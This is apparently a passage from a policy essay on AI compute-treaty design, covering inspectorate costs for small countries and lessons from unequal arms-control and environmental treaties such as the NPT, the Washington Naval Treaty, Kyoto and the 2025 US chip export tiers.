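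Article VI of MIRI's agreement would make new chips harder to hide by having officials track each one from the factory until it was installed in a declared facility. After a few years, most of the chips that could go missing would be those made before tracking began. The risk is highest at the start, before inspectors have accounted for this existing stock. A treaty could avoid the mistake of the 1974 protocol by beginning with a full count in every country and offering the light regime only afterwards. However, inspectors would then have to visit many countries that turned out to have no chips to count.

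### The cost of a national inspectorate

Even a country that faces light inspections needs officials to carry out its side of the treaty. Under MIRI's agreement, every member must have an agency that keeps in touch with AI researchers, punishes banned research and provides a secure place to report accidental discoveries. It must also search for clusters, oversee chip sales, protect whistleblowers and send a representative to the body that defines banned research.

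The Miotti and Wasil draft requires less international monitoring but more domestic regulation, because its lower threshold covers training runs that a single H100 could complete. Even a country with no large data centre, and therefore no dangerous run to halt, would have to test its plans for halting one.

Much of this work costs the same whether a country has many chips or few. If the smallest workable inspectorate has 20 staff and costs $2 million a year, Corland would pay $10,000 for each of its 200 chips, about a third of the price of an H100 in 2025. Arland, which has a million chips, could spend 100 times as much and still pay only $200 a chip. Both countries would have the same duty under the treaty, but Corland would pay 50 times as much per chip.

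Small countries could share the work. Brazil and Argentina already have a joint agency that accounts for and inspects nuclear material in both countries. Caribbean states could set up a similar regional inspectorate for AI chips, with one team of specialists instead of a dozen national offices that would each struggle to hire their own. Each government would still need laws that let the shared inspectors enter buildings and demand records.

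The international agency could also help. The IAEA's COMPASS programme, which began in 2020, trains and equips the national authorities that keep nuclear accounts. It started a new cycle in 2024 with Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana. Bolivia gave up its small quantities protocol in the same year, so it received help as its duties increased. But helping four countries at a time would be far too slow for a treaty that gave every member 120 days to find its clusters.

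The budget that MIRI's Executive Council would pay does not cover national inspectorates. The leading states have reason to help fund those too, because chips hidden in Corland would also endanger them. Sending their own officials would save on training, but Corland might not want American or Chinese inspectors doing the work of its police and customs officers. Paying for local staff, or using staff from the international agency, would probably cause less trouble.

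Whoever pays, the treaty should avoid a sudden jump in costs when a country leaves the light regime. If a university's purchase of a seventeenth chip, even for crop disease research, required Corland to pay for resident inspectors and a new secure building, the government would be tempted to overlook the purchase. The agency could reduce that temptation by covering the extra cost for the first few years after a country crossed the threshold.

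## Whether treaties with unequal duties have won and kept members

A government that finds a treaty unfair can refuse to sign it or, under most treaties, leave later. People who design AI treaties disagree about how often this would happen. Scher and colleagues expect almost every state to join a coalition led by the United States and China, while Stauffacher expects broad acceptance only if the leading states share their technology. Nobody can test either prediction on an AI treaty, so the evidence comes from other treaties, some with unequal terms and some with equal ones, that governments have joined, refused or left over the past century.

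### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty got its members

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has one of the largest memberships of any treaty, although its terms are openly unequal. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) gives it 191 parties. Finke gives 190, probably because counts differ over North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and neither did South Sudan, which became independent in 2011. Of the nine states that have nuclear weapons, only the five whose weapons the treaty accepts are clearly members.

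Membership took decades to reach this level. Robichaud writes in Asterisk that it grew from 46 states to 91 by 1975. The early hold-outs included France and China, which already had the bomb, and Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, which had active weapons programmes. All five joined in the 1990s. The treaty was as unequal then as in 1968, so greater fairness can't explain why they joined. France and China could join as nuclear-weapon states and keep their arsenals. South Africa had dismantled its six warheads, and Argentina and Brazil had returned to civilian rule and begun inspecting each other's nuclear sites.

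Robichaud thinks security guarantees, export controls and the threat of sanctions or force did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the United States repeated its promises to defend allies in Europe and Asia that did not have nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed its own allies' nuclear ambitions. Countries that exported nuclear technology agreed on a list of items they would supply only if the buyer accepted inspections. The US Central Intelligence Agency had predicted that ten more countries might acquire nuclear weapons, but only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did.

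He also thinks a growing norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered more than any of these. This is harder to establish, because a government under American protection could easily conclude that it didn't need a bomb. But security guarantees can't be the whole explanation, since most of Africa and Latin America never had a nuclear alliance comparable to NATO.

Although non-nuclear states accepted stricter limits than nuclear states, some of them got equal terms with their neighbours. Under the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed, each country gave up nuclear weapons on the same terms as the others. This mattered because the rival that many non-nuclear states feared most was also non-nuclear. Argentina, for example, could tolerate American warheads more easily than Brazilian ones.

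### India and "nuclear apartheid"

China, India's main rival, attacked India in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, early enough to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India sought international security guarantees during the 1960s and found none. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to the prime minister, defended the five nuclear tests that India carried out in May 1998. The phrase "nuclear apartheid" became the best-known charge against the treaty.

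Singh objected partly to unequal legal status. India had called for a non-discriminatory treaty in 1965 and would not accept one that permanently divided states into nuclear haves and have-nots. But he used "apartheid" to describe unequal protection. As he saw it, nuclear weapons protected the Americas, most of Europe, Russia, Japan, South Korea and Australasia, China had its own, and only Africa and southern Asia were left out. A security guarantee might have answered the complaint about protection without changing the treaty's two classes.

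Singh also objected when the NPT's members made the treaty permanent in 1995. It had originally run for 25 years, and non-nuclear members could threaten to let it lapse if the five nuclear members did not disarm. They gave up that threat in return for promises that included a test-ban treaty, regular reviews and work towards a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. Singh argued that the extension made an unequal arrangement permanent and pushed India from keeping a nuclear option to building an open arsenal.

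Weiss (2010), in *India and the NPT*, is more sceptical, describing a dual-track strategy in which India developed nuclear weapons while criticising the regime as discriminatory and proposing disarmament. A government that wants nuclear weapons has good reason to call a ban on them unfair, but India's record on other treaties gives the complaint some support. Singh points out that India was an original party to the conventions banning biological and chemical weapons, which apply the same prohibition to every member. India declared a stock of mustard gas and had destroyed it by 2009, although chemical weapons were also much less useful to it than nuclear ones.

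Because India stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, US law and the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group both barred peaceful nuclear trade with it (Levine, 2015, *When Strategic Optimism and Nonproliferation Collide*). The Bush administration began to lift the ban in 2005, and Congress approved a nuclear cooperation agreement in 2008. Brookings' *Good day for India, bad day for non proliferation* warned that non-nuclear states such as Brazil, Japan and South Korea might come to see the treaty as an anachronism and reconsider their restraint. None of these three has left. The exception probably did less damage than Brookings feared because few members wanted a bomb badly enough to accept decades of sanctions.

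### North Korea's exit and Iran's debate

North Korea is the only member to have used the NPT's withdrawal clause. It gave notice in 1993, reversed its decision before the notice period ended, and withdrew in 2003, blaming American hostility and an IAEA resolution. According to Finke, many members do not recognise the withdrawal. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 anyway. The case shows that other members can do little once a determined government leaves with the technology it needs.

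Iran may be the next state to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Since June 2025 the United States and Israel have repeatedly attacked its nuclear sites, and in 2026 a group of Iranian legislators introduced a bill to leave the treaty. One of them, Ebrahim Rezaei, wrote that membership had "brought us no benefit" and had not protected the country from attack by nuclear powers (Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*). In September the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, said the decision would depend on American behaviour (Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior*, 2026).

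On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints Iran's supreme leader, called on the authorities to discuss withdrawing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The next day Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) described intense debate in Iranian society and among its leaders. The foreign ministry has since said that it knows of no decision to leave and that Iran still considers itself bound by the treaty (Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*).

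These Iranian arguments are mostly about safety. Iran says that a member of the lower class agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, a member of the upper class bombed it, and the treaty offered no remedy. The United States replies that Iran broke its obligations first, and the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Iran counts as a member, although AP reported in May 2026 that inspectors still had no access to the sites that the United States bombed in June 2025.

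### Three failed reviews and a rival treaty

The NPT's members meet about every five years to review the treaty and try to adopt a final document by consensus. They last succeeded in 2010 (Jiji Press, *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*, 2026). Alvira (2025), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, lists members' grievances about slow progress on disarmament, weak security assurances and obstacles to peaceful nuclear technology. All three concern what the non-nuclear states got in return for promising not to acquire nuclear weapons.

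The conferences broke down over narrower disputes, though, and both times the objector was a nuclear-weapon state. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement in a dispute over a proposed conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

The NPT review conference of April and May 2026 failed mainly over Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), American diplomats insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, withdrew the text without a vote. Jiji Press instead attributes the failure to disagreement over disarmament. Viet said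 that more than one section caused difficulty, but called the sentence on Iran a very important reason.

To get even that far, negotiators had removed much of what the non-nuclear members wanted, including a direct call on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, which limited their arsenals until it expired in February 2026. Experts cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) thought the NPT would continue with less legitimacy. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

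Many non-nuclear states expressed their frustration by creating the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, which bans the weapons for every member on the same terms. Finke counts 95 signatories, none of which has nuclear weapons. The treaty is harder to leave than the NPT, because withdrawal takes twelve months' notice and a state at war stays bound until the war ends. But the ban so far applies only to states that had nothing to dismantle. A uniform compute cap would have the same problem if only states with few chips joined.

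### A ratio that Japan outgrew

The NPT kept most of its non-nuclear-weapon states for half a century, but the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 lost Japan, the most important member with a lower limit, after less than 13 years. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan had asked for 70% of the American figure, which its naval planners thought they needed to defend home waters, and got 60%. As compensation, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new naval bases or fortifications in much of the western Pacific, which made it harder for their larger fleets to fight near Japan.

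This was a reasonable bargain while Japan was poorer and wanted to avoid an arms race it would have lost. But the ratio was fixed, and nationalist officers treated it as a humiliation. In 1934 talks, Japan demanded the same upper limit for all three leading navies. The United States and Britain refused, and that December Japan gave the required two years' notice. Under the treaty, one state's notice ended the limits for everyone, so they lapsed at the end of 1936.

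Japan had other reasons to withdraw besides the ratio. It had already invaded Manchuria and announced that it would leave the League of Nations, and a government planning conquest might well have abandoned an equal limit too. Japan also had the shipyards to act on its resentment of the ratio. France and Italy, which had even smaller allowances, did not give notice to withdraw, although in 1930 they refused to accept further limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

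Finke calls the treaty relatively successful, and it restrained battleship building for over a decade. It might have lasted longer if Japan had been able to earn a higher allowance by meeting an agreed test. But a higher allowance would have removed the advantage that persuaded the United States to sign.

### A delay and a fund for developing countries

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and aerosols. It gave developing countries lighter duties, letting those with low consumption start ten years later than other members. China and India still refused to join. They used few CFCs at the time, but hundreds of millions of their citizens would soon want refrigerators, so the treaty could not succeed without the two countries.

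In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to create a fund, paid for by developed countries, to cover developing countries' extra costs of replacing CFCs and other ozone-depleting chemicals. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. All members had to give up CFCs completely, generally by 1996 for developed countries and by 2010 for developing ones, including China and India. Every member of the United Nations has now joined.

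The protocol also gave the recipients a way to hold the donors to their promise. It states that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on the money and technology that developed countries provide. The two groups have equal seats on the committee that runs the fund. Members can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds everybody if it wins two-thirds of the vote overall and a majority in each group. Under a similar rule for compute thresholds, neither the leading states nor the others could lower a cap alone.

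The timing of China's and India's decisions suggests that the fund contributed to this success. But the treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, so a country that stayed out risked losing supplies and export markets. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes that most factories could afford to adopt. Because these conditions all existed together, nobody can say how many countries would have joined for the money alone.

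### Limits on developed states only

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits only for developed states, which together promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. Almost all developing countries joined, but membership required almost nothing of them, so their joining is little evidence that the terms were fair.

The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Five months before the final negotiations, the Senate voted 95 to 0 to oppose any agreement that limited developed countries' emissions without also limiting developing countries' emissions in the same period. The resolution also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the US economy. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never submitted it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. Canada later withdrew, and Japan and Russia refused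 new targets for the period after 2012.

The Kyoto Protocol is the closest precedent for heavier duties on leading AI states, and it is discouraging. China was in the lighter class, and it overtook the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide before the first targets took effect. American politicians could then argue, with some justice, that the protocol restrained their country and exempted its main competitor. Sorting states by their AI chips would avoid putting a leading state in the lighter class.

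The Paris Agreement of 2015 made members' duties more equal. Every member must submit a plan to limit its emissions but chooses the contents itself. Developed members must provide money for developing ones and are encouraged to lead on cutting emissions. Finke counts 194 parties and says only the United States has withdrawn, which it did twice. When President Trump announced the first withdrawal in 2017, he complained that China could keep increasing its emissions for years. More equal terms had not ended that complaint, so Kyoto's tiers were probably only part of the reason the United States refused to join that treaty.

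Softer duties also make membership a weaker sign of what a government is doing. Members of the Paris Agreement had to submit new climate plans by February 2025, but only 57 had done so by that September. A government can easily remain in the agreement while doing very little.

### What happened to equal treaties

Equal terms have a better record in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons for all 193 of its members. No member has withdrawn, though Egypt and North Korea have never signed and Israel has signed but not ratified. The United States and Russia, which had the largest stockpiles, accepted the same ban as everyone else. The United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in 2023.

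States also had reasons besides fairness to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. It restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members, so a country with a chemical industry has a commercial reason to join. Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes and used chemical weapons again afterwards. Armies could also give up chemical weapons more easily because they had substitutes.

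The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 also has one rule for every member. Well over 170 states have ratified it, but it has never entered into force because it requires ratification by all 44 named states that had nuclear reactors when they negotiated it. Nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and the US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

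Singh argued that the equal wording hid an unequal effect. When the ban opened for signature, the five nuclear-weapon states already had data from more than 2,000 tests, while India had data from one. A low compute cap that let American and Chinese companies keep their existing models would be open to the same criticism. Singh also complained that negotiators added the entry rule at the last minute to pressure India into joining, but the rule strengthened India's position by giving it a veto over the treaty.

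The Kyoto Protocol used a threshold instead. To take effect, it needed ratification by 55 states, including developed states that had produced at least 55% of the developed world's carbon dioxide in 1990. After the United States refused, the treaty could not reach that share without Russia, which had produced about 17%, because the other developed states had produced only about 47%. Russia ratified in 2004, once the European Union had agreed to support its entry to the World Trade Organization. A threshold gives each large state less power than a list of required states does, though one refusal can let the next state demand much more in return for ratifying.

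Equal duties also don't stop states from leaving a treaty when they feel threatened. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty placed equal limits on American and Soviet missile defences, and the United States withdrew in 2002 because it wanted protection from terrorists and smaller hostile states. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, citing the threat from Russia, which has never joined. An AI treaty with equal limits could also lose members if a hostile state outside it kept training larger models.

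| Treaty | Who had the easier terms | Could a state change class? | Compensation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | United States and Britain | No | Limits on American and British bases in the western Pacific | Japan gave notice in 1934 and the limits ended in 1936 |
| NPT | Five nuclear-weapon states | No | Peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks | Nearly universal; North Korea left, and India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out |
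| Montreal Protocol | Developing countries | The delay ran out on a set date | Fund for new equipment and chemicals | Universal |
| Kyoto Protocol | Developing countries | By amending the list of targets | Investment in return for emission credits | United States refused; Canada left |
| Paris Agreement | Developing countries, slightly | Each state sets its own targets | Climate finance | Nearly universal; United States left twice |
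| Chemical Weapons Convention | None | One class | Trade in chemicals and help if attacked | Nearly universal; no withdrawals |
| Test-ban treaty | None in the text | One class | Shared monitoring data | Not in force |

### The American chip tiers of 2025

The United States briefly tried a tiered system for AI chips, but imposed it by regulation without seeking other countries' consent. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a rule that divided the world into three groups. The top group, made up of the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips almost freely. About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy practically none.

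All other countries were in the middle group, each with a basic limit of about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips did not count towards the limit, and companies that met American security standards could apply for much larger allowances. A government could double its country's limit by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same basic limit as Switzerland, with nine million.

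This was generous by the standards of the AI treaty drafts. At 40% of their top speed, 50,000 H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about 14 hours and a 10^26 FLOP run in 58 days. The rule was meant to keep the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries, and it did not limit what those countries trained.

Many countries in the middle group objected anyway. The group included 17 of the European Union's 27 members, among them Poland and Portugal, and the European Commission protested that the rule divided the EU's single market. Nvidia called the rule an overreach. Microsoft warned that countries in the middle group would turn to Chinese suppliers if they couldn't count on American ones.

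On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. The same week, Trump visited Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both in the middle group, to announce large sales of AI chips.

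This case doesn't prove that tiers of this kind always fail, because a new president had inherited the rule from his predecessor and the companies that wanted it gone were among the most valuable in the world. The middle group's limits were also not part of a treaty, so the case can't show whether that group would have accepted them in return for a vote or a share of the benefits. It does show that the state at the top may be the one that abandons the tiers, because its companies lose sales every time it turns a customer away. The suppliers in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would face the same temptation.

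### How much of this applies to AI

The cases are few, and their terms are not random, because negotiators choose terms they think governments will accept. Proposals that governments reject seldom become treaties. The Baruch Plan, for example, never did, so it does not appear in any count of members. The record therefore overstates how willing governments are to accept proposed treaties.

Counting members also gives the same weight to Malta and India. For a treaty on a shared danger, it matters most whether the states able to cause that danger have joined. The NPT has lasted despite three nuclear-armed states staying outside it and one leaving, partly because those states had their own reasons not to use their weapons. An AI treaty could work with as many hold-outs if it only had to slow the technology's spread, but perhaps not if it had to prevent even one uncontrollable system.

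The NPT also had time to grow, taking five years to reach 91 members and another two decades to bring in its most important hold-outs. An AI treaty would have less time, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. The Montreal Protocol's ten-year delay would be even harder to copy, because ten extra years of unrestricted AI training could defeat the treaty, whereas a factory that made CFCs for another decade did limited, roughly predictable damage. Financial assistance would be easier to include in an AI treaty, because a fund for inspectors, computing or access to models does not require anyone to exceed the cap.

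Security guarantees may not transfer well either. The United States could promise to retaliate if somebody attacked Japan, and Japan could reasonably expect this to deter an attack. Threatening the country that built an AI system cannot deter the system from escaping its developers' control. A leading state could promise help against AI-enabled cyberattacks or early access to defensive tools, but an ally would struggle to judge in advance how well these would work.

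The grievances of Japan in the 1930s and India since the 1960s seem the most likely to recur. Both were growing powers with a rival that had better terms, and the treaties gave them no way to join the upper class. India would be in much the same position under an AI treaty that gave China permanent privileges by name. It already has large data centres and many engineers, and the United States has not promised to defend it. If India's government refused to sign, it could reuse most of the arguments in Singh's article.
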